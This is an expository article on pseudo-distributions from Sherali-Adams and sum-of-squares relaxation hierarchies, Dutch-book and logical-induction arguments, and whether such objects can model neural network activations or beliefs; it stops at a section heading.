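# Pseudo-distributions from convex relaxation hierarchies as models of neural network internals

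## What a pseudo-distribution is

A pseudo-distribution assigns an average value to simple functions of some variables, as a probability distribution does. These averages pass a fixed list of consistency checks that every real probability distribution passes. The list has to be short enough for a computer to work through, so the averages can pass every check even though no probability distribution could produce them.

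Pseudo-distributions come from optimization. Many optimization problems involve finding the best setting of a large number of yes-or-no variables, and trying every setting takes far too long. A convex relaxation replaces the set of true solutions with a larger, smoother set that a computer can search quickly. The points of this larger set behave much like probability distributions over solutions. Relaxations come in hierarchies, where each higher level enforces more constraints and takes more computation. Sherali-Adams is a hierarchy of linear programs (optimization under linear inequalities). Sum-of-squares, or SoS, is a hierarchy of semidefinite programs, in which a matrix of unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Shor, Parrilo, Nesterov and Lasserre each developed SoS independently, according to the University of Washington lecture notes *The sum-of-squares hierarchy and the proofs-to-algorithms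 paradigm* (2025).

A neural network computes its output through many simple units, and the number a unit outputs on a given input is its activation. To interpret a network, or to notice when it is behaving oddly, people need a way to reason about the joint behavior of thousands or billions of activations. A full table of that behavior would be too large to write down, so one question is whether a pseudo-distribution is the right substitute. One view is that pseudo-distributions are what coherent belief looks like for a reasoner with limited computing power. Another is that good estimates of a network's activations need not fit any distribution or pseudo-distribution. A third is that relaxations are useful for proving safety bounds but should not be treated as beliefs, and a fourth is that ordinary probability distributions are enough.

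### Two things the distribution could be about

A distribution over a network's activations x₁, …, xₙ could be an analyst's model of the network, or it could describe the network's own beliefs, and the two cases raise different problems.

In the first case, an analyst studies the network from outside and wants to know how its activations behave over a range of inputs. Suppose the inputs are strings of 1,000 bits, all equally likely. Each string produces one list of activations, so the rule for drawing inputs fixes a joint distribution of x₁, …, xₙ. An exact average over that distribution is a sum of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, which is too many to compute, so the analyst has to sample or approximate by reasoning about the weights. Either way, there is a true answer to score the approximation against.

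A network's own beliefs are what its activations encode about the world or the problem it is solving, and there may be no genuine probability distribution that matches them. *A different type of pseudo* (2015), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, comes closest to a worked example. If a logical formula has exactly one satisfying assignment, a reasoner who has not found it might want to say that the variable x₇ is true with probability 60%. But every clause of the formula must hold with certainty, so a genuine distribution can give no weight to any other assignment, and the probability that x₇ is true must be 0 or 1. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, no distribution over solutions exists. A pseudo-distribution can still put x₇ at 0.6 in both cases, as long as a certain kind of limited proof cannot derive the contradiction. The post is about limited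 observers in general, and it is a further hypothesis that a trained neural network is one.

A set of averages is unrealizable if no genuine distribution produces it. In an analyst's model, such a set is therefore an approximation error, though perhaps a tolerable one. But it may be the only kind of description available for a network's beliefs about an impossible puzzle.

### Three variables that cannot all disagree

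The smallest useful example has three variables, each +1 or −1. An analyst could read them as three units that are either on or off. For a network's beliefs, they could be the colors of a triangle's three corners in a puzzle that asks for neighbors to differ. Suppose the evidence pushes every pair toward disagreement, and add up the three pairwise products:

S = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

A product is −1 when the pair disagrees and +1 when it agrees. The three variables have only two possible values, so at least one pair must agree. de Barros, Kujala and Oas (2015), in *Negative Probabilities and Contextuality*, list all eight outcomes. The sum of the three products, S, is +3 in the two outcomes where all three variables match and −1 in the other six. An average of −1s and +3s cannot fall below −1, so every true distribution satisfies E[S] ≥ −1. Equivalently, a pair picked at random disagrees at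 most two thirds of the time.

Their paper also describes a way to get around the bound. A firefly sits in a box with three visible faces, an observer may look at only two faces at once, and a hidden mechanism moves the firefly according to which two the observer picks. All three pairs can then disagree nearly always, because each pair comes from a different experiment. An analyst of a neural network, however, can see every activation in a single run, so if the analyst measures three on/off units on a single batch of inputs, the three averages never sum to less than −1. A sum below −1 means that the averages came from different batches or from an approximate calculation.

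### The Sherali-Adams checks

A moment is the average of a product of variables, and its degree is the number of factors. Both hierarchies use a pseudo-expectation Ẽ, a linear rule that assigns a value to every polynomial up to some degree d, with Ẽ[1] = 1. The hierarchies differ in which quantities they require to be non-negative.

Sherali-Adams requires honest probabilities on small sets of variables. Fleming, Kothari and Pitassi (2019), in *Semialgebraic Proofs and Efficient Algorithm Design*, define a degree-d pseudo-distribution of this kind as a family of genuine distributions μ_A, one for each set A of at most d variables, that agree wherever they overlap:

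μ_A(a) = Σ μ_B(b), summing over every b that extends a, whenever A ⊆ B and |B| ≤ d

In terms of averages, for variables of value ±1, the same condition reads

Ẽ[ ∏_{i∈A} (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 ] ≥ 0, for every set A of at most d variables and every choice of signs aᵢ

The product equals 1 when the variables in A show the pattern a and 0 otherwise, so its pseudo-expectation acts as that pattern's probability. If the problem imposes further inequalities, the pseudo-expectations of their products with these patterns must also be non-negative, up to total degree d. The family need not come from a single distribution over all n variables.

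The triangle passes every check at degree 2. Let each pair be (+1, −1) half the time and (−1, +1) the other half. Each variable is then equally likely to be +1 or −1 in both pairs that contain it, so the pairs agree on their overlaps. Each pairwise product averages −1, so Ẽ[S] = −3. No check on two variables can detect the contradiction, because it involves all three: if x₁ = +1, then x₂ = −1, so x₃ = +1, so x₁ = −1.

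### The sum-of-squares checks

SoS starts from the fact that a square is never negative. For even d, a degree-d SoS pseudo-expectation must satisfy

Ẽ[q²] ≥ 0, for every polynomial q of degree at most d/2

Constraints carry over in the natural way. A requirement f = 0 becomes Ẽ[f·g] = 0 for every polynomial g that keeps the total degree within d, and a requirement f ≥ 0 becomes Ẽ[f·q²] ≥ 0 under the same limit. For variables of value ±1 the constraint is xᵢ² = 1, so xᵢ² can be replaced by 1 wherever it occurs. (Level d in Fleming and colleagues' numbering of SoS is degree 2d.)

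The requirement that Ẽ[q²] ≥ 0 covers infinitely many polynomials q of degree at most d/2, but a single matrix is enough to check it. The moment matrix M has a row and a column for each monomial of degree at most d/2 (1, x₁, x₂ and so on), and its entry in row u and column v is Ẽ[u·v]. If q has coefficients c, then Ẽ[q²] = cᵀMc. The requirement therefore holds for every q exactly when M is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue, which computers can test quickly.

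For the triangle, one square does the work. Since each xᵢ² is 1,

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² = 3 + 2S

and the left side must have a non-negative pseudo-expectation, so Ẽ[S] ≥ −3/2. The bound is tight. Let each variable average 0 and each pairwise product average −1/2:

```
         1     x₁     x₂     x₃
1        1      0      0      0
x₁       0      1    −1/2   −1/2
x₂       0    −1/2     1    −1/2
x₃       0    −1/2   −1/2     1
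```

The eigenvalues are 0, 1, 3/2 and 3/2, all nonnegative, so the matrix passes. Notes from the University of Toronto describe the same solution as three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which is as far apart as three directions can be.

The distribution-like object behind these numbers is a pseudo-distribution. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the now-common definition, in which a degree-d pseudo-distribution is a function that gives each outcome a weight, with the weights summing to 1 and the square of every polynomial of degree at most d/2 averaging to at least 0. Individual weights may be negative. For the triangle, one such function gives 3/16 to each of the six mixed outcomes and −1/16 to each of the two outcomes where all three variables match. The weights sum to 1, every pairwise product averages −1/2,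 and the "probability" that all three variables match is −1/8.

| | Lowest average of S | Chance that a given pair disagrees | "Probability" that all three match |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distributions | −1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| SoS, degree 2 | −3/2 | 3/4 | −1/8 |
| Sherali-Adams, degree 2 | −3 | 1 | −1/2 |

The last column suggests how to close the gap. Sherali-Adams at degree 3 requires a genuine distribution on every set of three variables, which here is the whole system, so its bound becomes −1. SoS reaches the same bound at degree 4. The polynomial (1 + S)/4 equals 1 when all three variables match and 0 otherwise, so it equals its own square. Degree-4 SoS requires the square of any degree-2 polynomial to have a pseudo-expectation of at least 0, so Ẽ[(1 + S)/4] ≥ 0, which gives Ẽ[S] ≥ −1.

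The argument generalizes. Steurer (2014), in *Sum-of-squares method and approximation algorithms I*, points out that the indicator of a single outcome of n two-valued variables is a polynomial of degree n and equals its own square. At degree 2n, every weight is therefore non-negative and the pseudo-distribution is a real distribution. For Sherali-Adams, this happens at degree n, though side constraints can raise both degrees slightly. The hierarchies are useful only when a small degree d suffices, because the running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of d, and at d = n they are no faster than listing all the outcomes.

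### How the two hierarchies compare

The pair averages that true distributions of ±1 variables can produce form a shape called the cut polytope. Those that pass degree-2 SoS form a larger shape, the elliptope, and those that pass degree-4 SoS form a shape in between. *A Gramian Description of the Degree 4 Generalized Elliptope* (Bandeira and Kunisky, 2018) studies this intermediate shape. Imposing the triangle bound S ≥ −1 and its sign-flipped versions on every three variables gives another shape that contains the cut polytope, called the metric polytope. In general, neither the metric polytope nor the elliptope contains the other, as *On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope* (2026) notes. Bandeira and Kunisky found that degree-4 SoS enforces some inequalities that do not follow from the triangle bounds. They also gave a new proof that it does not enforce certain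 others, which are related to parity, so degree 4 describes the cut polytope exactly only in small cases like the triangle.

An example about stock pickers separates the two hierarchies at degree 2. In de Barros (2013), in *Decision Making for Inconsistent Expert Judgments Using Negative Probabilities*, three experts each know about one pair of companies. Each company's stock goes up (+1) or down (−1) with an average of 0. One expert puts the average of XY at −1, another puts XZ at −1/2, and the last puts YZ at 0. Every expert's view is coherent taken alone. But Suppes and Zanotti had proved that three such variables have a joint distribution if and only if

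−1 ≤ E[XY] + E[YZ] + E[XZ] ≤ 1 + 2·min{E[XY], E[YZ], E[XZ]}

and the experts' averages sum to −3/2. Degree-2 Sherali-Adams accepts them anyway, since each pair has a perfectly good distribution. Degree-2 SoS rejects them, even though −3/2 is a sum it tolerates in the symmetric case. The square (2X + 2Y + Z)² would have to average 9 + 2(−4 − 1 + 0) = −1. The reason is easy to see. If X and Y are exact opposites, then Z cannot lean against X without leaning toward Y by the same amount.

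SoS is not stricter than Sherali-Adams at every degree. A degree-d SoS pseudo-distribution guarantees genuine probabilities only on sets of up to d/2 variables, so at degree 2 even pairs can have negative "probabilities". For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ each average −1/2 and their product also averages −1/2. The moment matrix is positive semidefinite (it is the same matrix as in the triangle example, with the constant 1 replacing the third variable), yet the "probability" that both are +1 is −1/8. Fleming and colleagues show that SoS at degree 2d can do everything Sherali-Adams does at degree d. Sometimes it can do far more. SoS can refute the claim that n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes, one to a hole, at degree 4, whereas Sherali-Adams needs degree at least n − 1.

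### Either a pseudo-distribution or a refutation

So far a pseudo-distribution looks like a by-product of leaving some checks out. Duality gives it a more definite meaning. For constraints f₁ = 0, …, f_m = 0 on ±1 variables, exactly one of two things exists. One is a degree-d SoS pseudo-distribution that satisfies the constraints. The other is a degree-d refutation, which consists of polynomials gᵢ and hⱼ with

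Σ fᵢ·gᵢ + Σ hⱼ² = −1

where every term on the left has degree at most d. An equation like this proves that the constraints have no common solution. At a solution every fᵢ would be 0, and a sum of squares would then equal −1.

The two objects cannot both exist, because applying Ẽ to the equation would give a non-negative number on the left and −1 on the right. The proof that one of them must exist uses the convex cone of all polynomials of the form Σ fᵢ·gᵢ + Σ hⱼ². If −1 lies outside this cone, some hyperplane separates −1 from the cone, and the hyperplane's coefficients, suitably scaled, are the values of a pseudo-expectation.

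Both sides are visible in the triangle. Demand that S = −2, which is below what degree-2 SoS allows. A degree-2 refutation exists:

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − 2(S + 2) = −1

Now demand S = −3/2. The signed weights above satisfy every degree-2 check, so no degree-2 refutation can exist, although the demand is just as impossible as the first. The refutation appears at degree 4:

½(1 + S)² − 2(S + 3/2) = −1

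An unrealizable pseudo-distribution of degree d thus corresponds to a contradiction that no degree-d SoS proof can derive. Similarly, the smallest value of Ẽ[p] that degree-d SoS allows equals the largest c for which p ≥ c has a degree-d SoS proof. In the triangle, the identity S + 3/2 = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² proves the matching bound S ≥ −3/2.

For real-valued variables, the University of Washington notes assume a constraint that keeps the variables within some finite distance of zero, and the proof side then holds up to an arbitrarily small error. Variables that take only the values ±1 satisfy this constraint automatically. Fleming and colleagues call it a common misconception that solvers can always find a low-degree SoS proof efficiently when one exists, because for some systems the coefficients alone take exponentially many digits to write down.

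### The integrality gap

The integrality gap is how far a relaxation's optimal value is from the true optimal value. In the triangle, the lowest true value of S is −1 and the degree-2 SoS value is −3/2, so the gap is 1/2 as a difference or 3/2 as a ratio. For degree-2 Sherali-Adams, the ratio is 3.

Researchers usually reserve the term for the worst ratio over a family of problems. For maximizing weighted sums of products xᵢxⱼ, *Computing the Grothendieck constant of some graph classes* (Laurent and Varvitsiotis, 2011) shows that the ratio for degree-2 SoS is at most 3/2 on every graph that cannot be reduced to five mutually connected points by deleting and merging. The triangle is one of these graphs, and its ratio reaches 3/2.

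The ratio depends on how we state the objective. If we count the pairs that disagree instead of summing products, the triangle becomes an instance of maximum cut, the problem of splitting a graph's points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. *On the Integrality Gap of the Maximum-Cut Semidefinite Programming Relaxation in Fixed Dimension* (2018) studies this setting. For the triangle, the best true count is 2 and the relaxed count, from the same pseudo-distribution as before, is 9/4, so the ratio is only 9/8. A gap also describes the relaxed set only at its most extreme point for one objective. It doesn't measure how far off a pseudo-distribution chosen for another reason will be. For example, each of these relaxed sets also contains the distribution of three independent fair coins, which is a true distribution.

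### Real-valued activations and the Gaussian fact

Most activations are real numbers, not ±1, which changes what the degree-2 SoS checks guarantee. If the means and pair averages of unconstrained real variables pass these checks, some genuine distribution has those averages, as Steurer explains. Subtracting the means leaves a covariance matrix with no negative eigenvalue, and every such matrix is the covariance of some Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution in n dimensions.

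The triangle's averages also come from an actual distribution over real numbers. If we draw three independent standard Gaussian numbers, subtract their mean from each, and multiply by √(3/2), the results have mean 0, variance 1 and pairwise products averaging −1/2, so the average of S is −3/2. These averages are impossible only when every value must be exactly ±1. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* points out that three correlations of −1/2 do have a joint distribution if the variables may also take the value 0. For example, the three variables can be the numbers +1, 0 and −1 in random order.

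The standard algorithm for maximum cut samples from the matching Gaussian and keeps only the sign of each coordinate. For the triangle, each pair of coordinates has correlation −1/2, so their signs differ with probability 120/180 = 2/3. The signs therefore follow the best true distribution, even though no true distribution has the original averages.

If an analyst tracks only the means and covariances of a neural network's real-valued activations, and imposes no other constraint, some Gaussian always matches them, so calling the result a pseudo-distribution adds nothing. A pseudo-expectation can fail to match any actual distribution when it has degree 4 or higher and involves three or more real variables, or when the values must satisfy hard constraints. Neural networks have many such constraints. For example, a rectified linear unit outputs y = z when its input z is positive and y = 0 otherwise,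 which is equivalent to the polynomial conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

### Many pseudo-distributions, one estimate

A relaxation by itself gives a set of pseudo-expectations that pass the checks, rather than a single estimate. The set is convex, so any mixture of two members is also a member. Optimizing an objective such as S picks out an extreme part of the set, but even that can leave many values undetermined. In the triangle, fixing Ẽ[S] at −3/2 under degree-2 SoS forces every pairwise product to average −1/2. But Ẽ[x₁] can still be anything from −1 to +1, and the degree-2 checks don't constrain the triple product x₁x₂x₃.

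Anyone who wants a single number for a single activation therefore needs a further rule for choosing it. De Barros takes the signed distribution with the least total absolute weight, which keeps the negative part as small as possible. On the triangle with zero means, that total is 5/4, and every value of Ẽ[x₁x₂x₃] between −1/2 and 1/2 attains it, so the rule does not select a unique distribution. Without any rule, a solver returns whichever pseudo-distribution its search reaches.

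## The case for pseudo-distributions as a bounded reasoner's beliefs

The argument that pseudo-distributions are beliefs comes mainly from theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wrote the Windows on Theory post about a formula with one solution. Barak starts from the Bayesian view that a probability expresses the odds at which someone would bet. The 10^(10^10)-th digit of π is either a 7 or not, but nobody can compute it. It is sensible to put the chance of a 7 at 10%, and according to Barak, a person who does so would be right to take an 11-to-1 bet on it.

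This person has enough data but too little computing time. Ordinary probability theory can't represent the resulting uncertainty, because a distribution that is consistent with the known facts must also be consistent with everything that follows from them, however long the derivation.

### A puzzle with one solution

With the one-solution formula, a genuine distribution must put all its weight on the satisfying assignment. Each step toward that conclusion is trivial, since a clause such as "x₇ is false, or x₁₅ is true, or x₁₈ is true" just rules out weight on assignments that break it. But to satisfy all the clauses at once, the reasoner must be certain of an answer that may take years to find.

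Barak avoids this problem by requiring only that the belief satisfy Ẽ[T] ≥ α whenever the reasoner can deduce from the formula that some quantity T is at least α. Individual assignments may therefore have negative weight. Choosing SoS as the model of deduction makes this requirement precise, because the reasoner can then deduce whatever has a low-degree SoS proof.

A small puzzle shows how negative weights help. A shop sells three items, for $2, $3 and $4, and a customer's receipt comes to $5. Let a, b and c be 1 if the customer bought the item and 0 if not, so that 2a + 3b + 4c = 5. The only solution is a = b = 1 and c = 0. Now consider these weights:

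| Items bought | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $2 and $3 | $5 | 0.55 |
| $2 and $4 | $6 | 0.20 |
| $4 only | $4 | 0.20 |
| $3 and $4 | $7 | 0.10 |
| all three | $9 | −0.05 |

The average total is $5, as it should be. The average squared error is 0.20·1 + 0.20·1 + 0.10·4 − 0.05·16 = 0. In a genuine distribution, an average squared error of 0 would mean that every outcome with nonzero weight has the right total, which is how certainty arose before. Here the average is 0 because the negative weight on the worst answer cancels the squared errors of the others.

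These averages pass every degree-2 SoS check. They give the $2 item a 70% chance, the $3 item 60%, and the $4 item, which the customer didn't buy, 45%. The degree measures how hard the reasoner has thought, and at degree 4 the uncertainty disappears. Multiplying the equation by ab gives abc = 0. Multiplying it by ac and by bc then gives ac = 0 and bc = 0, so multiplying it by c gives c = 2ac + 3bc = 0.

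### A belief about vertex 17

In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* (2016), Barak applies the idea to a well-known hard problem. A clique is a set of vertices (points) in a graph that are all joined to each other. In a random graph on n = 1,000,000 vertices, where a fair coin decides whether to join each pair, the largest clique almost certainly has fewer than 40 vertices. Suppose we then choose k = 100 vertices at random and join every pair of them. An exhaustive search would find this planted clique, but the best known fast methods need k to be of order √n, which here is 1,000.

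The graph determines whether vertex 17 is in the clique, so the true probability is 0 or 1. A reasoner who can't find the clique can still start with the prior k/n, or 0.01%, and then look at evidence that is easy to check. If vertex 17 had fewer than 99 neighbors, it could not be in the clique. If it isn't joined to vertex 27, the two cannot both be in the clique.

A vertex's number of neighbors, called its degree (unrelated to the degree of a polynomial), also gives weaker evidence. For a vertex outside the clique, the degree follows a bell curve with mean n/2 = 500,000 and standard deviation √n/2 = 500. Membership raises the mean by about 50, because about half of the 99 edges to other members would have been there anyway. Suppose vertex 17 has 501,000 neighbors. The ratio of the two bell curves at that point is about 1.2, so the reasoner should raise the probability from 0.01% to about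 0.012%. In general, if a vertex has √n more neighbors than average, the reasoner should multiply its probability by 1 + ck/√n, for some constant c.

Now suppose that someone lied and there is no planted clique. A reasoner who can't tell the two kinds of graph apart will still believe that vertex 17 has a 0.012% chance of belonging to the clique. Barak compares this to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. Such a belief looks absurd, but a reasoner with limited time can't avoid it.

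### Pseudo-calibration

The reasoner could also count the triangles that contain vertex 17, or larger patterns, and each count would call for its own correction. The corrections quickly become unmanageable. Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016), in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, replaced them all with one condition, which they call pseudo-calibration:

E_{G random} [ Ẽ_G[f(G, x)] ] = E_{(G, x) planted} [ f(G, x) ], for every simple f

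On the left, G is a purely random graph, and Ẽ_G gives the reasoner's beliefs about an imagined clique x. On the right, G contains a planted clique and x is that clique, with xᵢ = 1 for its members and 0 for all other vertices. A function f is simple if it is a low-degree polynomial in the edges of G and the variables x. The condition requires that, for simple f, beliefs about the imagined clique match the facts about real cliques on average.

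Many rules for forming beliefs would satisfy this. Barak and colleagues therefore also require Ẽ_G to be a low-degree polynomial in the edges, which leaves exactly one choice. To see why, suppose each pair of vertices has the sign +1 if they are joined and −1 if they aren't, and let χ_T be the product of these signs over a set T of pairs. Different products are uncorrelated in a random graph, so setting f = x_S·χ_T in the condition, where x_S is the product of the xᵢ for i in S, gives the coefficient of χ_T in Ẽ_G[x_S].

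The right side gives the value of that coefficient. If T includes a pair that isn't wholly inside the planted clique, that pair's sign is a fair coin flip and the average is 0. If every pair is inside, χ_T = 1. So the coefficient is the probability that all the vertices in S and T are in the clique. *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023) uses a version in which each vertex joins the clique independently with probability k/n, and there the result is

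Ẽ_G[x_S] = Σ_T (k/n)^|V(T) ∪ S| · χ_T(G)

where V(T) is the set of vertices that T touches, and the sum covers every T for which V(T) ∪ S has at most τ vertices, for some cutoff τ.

For vertex 17, the empty set T contributes the prior, k/n = 0.0001. Each pair that includes vertex 17 adds (k/n)² if the two vertices are joined and subtracts it if they aren't. Vertex 17 has 501,000 neighbors, about 2,000 more than its non-neighbors, so the pairs add a total of 2,000 × 0.0001² = 0.00002. The belief rises by a factor of 1.2, the same as in the Bayesian calculation.

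The hard part is to show that squares have non-negative pseudo-expectations. The theorem of Barak and colleagues is that, for some constant c, whenever

k ≤ n^(1/2 − c·√(d/log n))

a random graph has, with high probability, a degree-d pseudo-distribution over cliques of size k. It gives 0 to any product that includes two unjoined vertices, its values Ẽ[xᵢ] sum to k, and it passes all the SoS checks. For any fixed d, the exponent approaches 1/2 as n grows. A reasoner limited to degree-d proofs can therefore consistently believe in a clique of nearly √n vertices, although the largest real one has about 2 log₂ n.

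The best case for calling these numbers beliefs comes from the failure of an earlier attempt. Feige and Krauthgamer had used a simpler rule that gives 0 to every set that isn't a clique and the same value to all cliques of the same size, so vertex 17 stays at k/n however many neighbors it has. Once k is well above n^(1/3), the rule fails a degree-4 check because it gives a negative value to a square that compares vertex 17's membership with the number of clique members joined to it. In this case, a reasoner who ignores relevant evidence, the number of neighbors, becomes inconsistent in a way that low-degree checks detect.

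But the checks alone don't produce the beliefs. The planted distribution acts as a prior, and it doesn't appear in the theorem's statement. A solver that only looks for a feasible pseudo-distribution need not return the calibrated one. *Machinery for Proving Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds on Certification Problems* (2020) describes pseudo-calibration as a heuristic for constructing a candidate. Calibration alone is also a weak requirement. Barak points out that an observer who ignores the graph and always answers k/n is calibrated too.

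### A logic of averages

Someone can use the same mathematics without believing in a distribution that doesn't exist. Juba (2019), in *Polynomial-Time Probabilistic Reasoning with Partial Observations via Implicit Learning in Probability Logics*, treats low-degree SoS as a logic for questions about a real but unknown distribution. The user states some constraints and some bounds on averages, and an algorithm checks in polynomial time whether a low-degree proof shows that they conflict.

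Juba's example concerns the level X of a protein in a population. The level counts as high when it exceeds 10, and at least 10% of people have a high level. Can the average be below 1? Let h be 1 for people with a high level and 0 for everyone else. Then

10(h − 0.1) + h(X − 10) − X(h² − h) + (1 − h)²X = X − 1

The first term on the left has a non-negative average because at least 10% of people have h = 1. The second is never negative because X is at least 10 whenever h = 1. The third is zero because h² = h, and the fourth is never negative because it is a square times a non-negative level. So the average of X is at least 1, and the proof has degree 3.

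Juba also relates degree to ordinary deduction. With clauses written as linear inequalities, degree 1 is enough for the simplest rule, that a clause's last option must hold if all the others have failed. Another common method is to assume a value for a variable, reach a contradiction, and conclude the opposite. Each nested layer of such assumptions adds at most one to the degree.

The system can also learn from partial examples, each a draw from the distribution with some of its values hidden. The algorithm gives each partial example its own pseudo-expectation over the hidden values and requires their average to match the overall one, within sampling error. If the user's constraints and bounds are true, the algorithm accepts them with high probability. If they are false, it rejects them whenever some additional facts complete a low-degree refutation and the partial examples almost always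 confirm those facts. Nobody has to write these facts down or even know what they are. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the refutation's size, but only logarithmically with the number of variables.

Juba names two weaknesses of pseudo-distributions. Users can query the tractable versions about only a few variables at a time. They also generally can't specify that two variables are independent, because that would put a product of two unknown averages into the optimization. The second weakness matters for neural networks because heuristic estimators (algorithms that turn a set of arguments into a best guess) usually treat quantities as independent until given an argument that connects them.

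### The Dutch book objection

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person who takes them but together lose money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that rational odds must obey the laws of probability. The odds from an unrealizable pseudo-distribution don't obey them, so it seems that anyone who bets at those odds could be made to lose money whatever happens.

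In the triangle from the previous section, at most two of the three pairs can disagree, but degree-2 SoS lets each pair disagree with probability 3/4. A bookmaker offers a reasoner with these beliefs three tickets, one for each pair, that pay $1 if the pair disagrees. The reasoner thinks 75 cents is a fair price for each and buys all three for $2.25. At most two tickets pay, so the reasoner loses at least 25 cents.

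A Dutch book exists against any pseudo-distribution that gives unrealizable odds. *Betting on Quantum Objects* (2017) restates a theorem of Kühr and Mundici that a set of odds avoids every Dutch book exactly when it is a mixture of genuine outcomes or a limit of such mixtures, and unrealizable odds are neither.

The defense is that a bookmaker still has to find a set of bets that the reasoner will accept and that is sure to lose money. Let g be the reasoner's total payoff from a set of bets, and suppose a degree-d SoS proof shows that g ≤ −ε for some positive ε. Then −ε − g is a sum of squares plus multiples of the constraints. A degree-d pseudo-expectation gives this a non-negative value, so Ẽ[g] ≤ −ε. The reasoner therefore expects to lose at least ε and turns the bets down. So any SoS proof that an acceptable set of bets must lose has degree higher than d. With the three tickets, degree-2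 proofs show only that the total payout is at most $2.25, and it takes degree 4 to lower this bound to $2.

*Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality* (Benavoli, Facchini et al., 2017) builds a theory of rational betting on this idea. The classical theory requires a person to accept every bet that cannot lose and refuse every bet that is certain to lose. When payoffs are polynomials, telling these bets apart is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast way to do it. The paper's version requires a person to accept a bet when its payoff is a sum of squares, and to refuse it when an SoS proof of the same degree shows that it must lose. By this standard, a person who accepts a losing bet is not irrational if they could not recognize it as one.

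*Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics (Extended version)* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2019), a later paper about quantum theory, proved that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that the person's commitments include a sure loss, or Dutch book, that the limited proofs can't detect. The second is that the only distributions that fit the commitments have negative probabilities.

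This defense looks strongest when the alternative is holding a genuine distribution. In the receipt puzzle, any genuine distribution other than the exact answer gives some probability to a total that isn't $5. A reasoner with those beliefs would pay for a ticket that wins if the total isn't $5, and anyone who has seen the receipt knows the ticket is worthless. Reasoners who can't solve the puzzle are exploitable either way, but a bookmaker has to do at least some work to exploit one who holds a pseudo-distribution.

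But the bookmaker can use methods other than SoS. Listing the triangle's eight outcomes is enough to show that the three tickets together guarantee the reasoner a loss. For some large problems, such as systems of parity equations, other fast methods find contradictions that low-degree SoS misses. The theorem therefore protects the reasoner only against bookmakers limited to SoS reasoning of the same degree or lower.

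A more cautious reasoner could avoid the problem by quoting two prices. For the three tickets together, degree-2 SoS allows any value from $0 to $2.25. If the constraints have a solution, a reasoner who buys only at the bottom of this range and sells only at the top can never be guaranteed to lose money, because the range includes the value under every genuine distribution. But this reasoner is using the relaxation as a bound, and no longer has the single number that made the relaxation look like a belief.

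### Traders with limited time

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the Dutch book condition in another way. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as daily prices in a market for logical statements, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A slow process of deduction releases new theorems every day. Traders can use any strategy that runs in polynomial time. The reasoner is called a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm for constructing a logical inductor.

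Among other things, this condition implies that prices become fully coherent in the limit, and that the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n if no efficient method predicts the digits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition that if prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that a fast method could identify, a trader could use it to make money, so prices must come to reflect it.

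A degree-d pseudo-distribution passes all its checks immediately, on a single problem, but it never learns anything beyond them. A logical inductor eventually learns every efficiently checkable pattern, but the probabilities it assigns on any particular day can be badly inconsistent. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their logical induction algorithm is impractical and has poor guarantees on how fast it converges.

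A reasoner who stayed at degree 2 forever would also fail their test. Suppose the market offers shares in the three pairs of a new triangle each day, and the reasoner always prices each share at 75 cents. A trader who sells one share in each pair collects $2.25 and pays out at most $2, earning at least 25 cents a day, so the total profit grows without limit. The trader only needs to know that at most two of the three shares can pay out. If good beliefs must pass this test, no fixed degree is enough, and the reasoner must be able to learn the inequalities that its current degree misses.

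### From reasoners to neural networks

An analyst's uncertainty about a network's average activations is like uncertainty about a digit of π, because the analyst lacks only the computing time to find the answer. Juba's logic also fits this case fairly well, because recordings of some units on some inputs are partial examples from a genuine distribution.

Unicorns have no counterpart in a neural network, because its activations always have a real joint distribution. The defense against Dutch books is also weaker. A bookmaker who suspects that three units can't all disagree can run the network on a few thousand inputs and count, without having to prove it. The difficulty of proof protects the analyst's odds only for events too rare to appear in a sample. Pseudo-calibration would also need a prior over networks in place of the planted distribution, and it isn't clear what that prior should be.

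A network that solves puzzles is closer to Barak's observer. It does a limited amount of computation, it may receive a puzzle with no solution, and its training data could supply the prior. Imagine a network trained on graphs with planted cliques to output the probability that each vertex is in the clique. Training would push these probabilities toward calibration. Given a purely random graph, the network would presumably still output probabilities, much as pseudo-calibration prescribes. But training on one vertex at a time puts no direct pressure on the network's estimates for pairs, and the SoS checks involve pairs and larger sets. Calibrated outputs for single vertices are therefore weak evidence that the network computes them from a pseudo-distribution.

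Betting tests on AI systems could in principle provide better evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in the probabilities that language-model agents state. It tests whether different descriptions of an event get the same probability, whether an event is at least as probable as any special case of it, and whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) compares a model's current forecast with the average of the forecasts it would make after a further observation. If the total variation distance between the two is D, a bookmaker can extract up to D/(1 + D) of the model's starting wealth, which is about 9% when D = 0.1.

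Failing these tests would count against both genuine distributions and pseudo-distributions, but passing them wouldn't distinguish the two, because a pseudo-distribution with valid probabilities for every pair of events also satisfies all of these conditions. Distinguishing them would require a test that uses combinations like the triangle's three tickets, which pass low-degree checks but are impossible under any genuine distribution.

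## The case for coherent estimates of a network's activations

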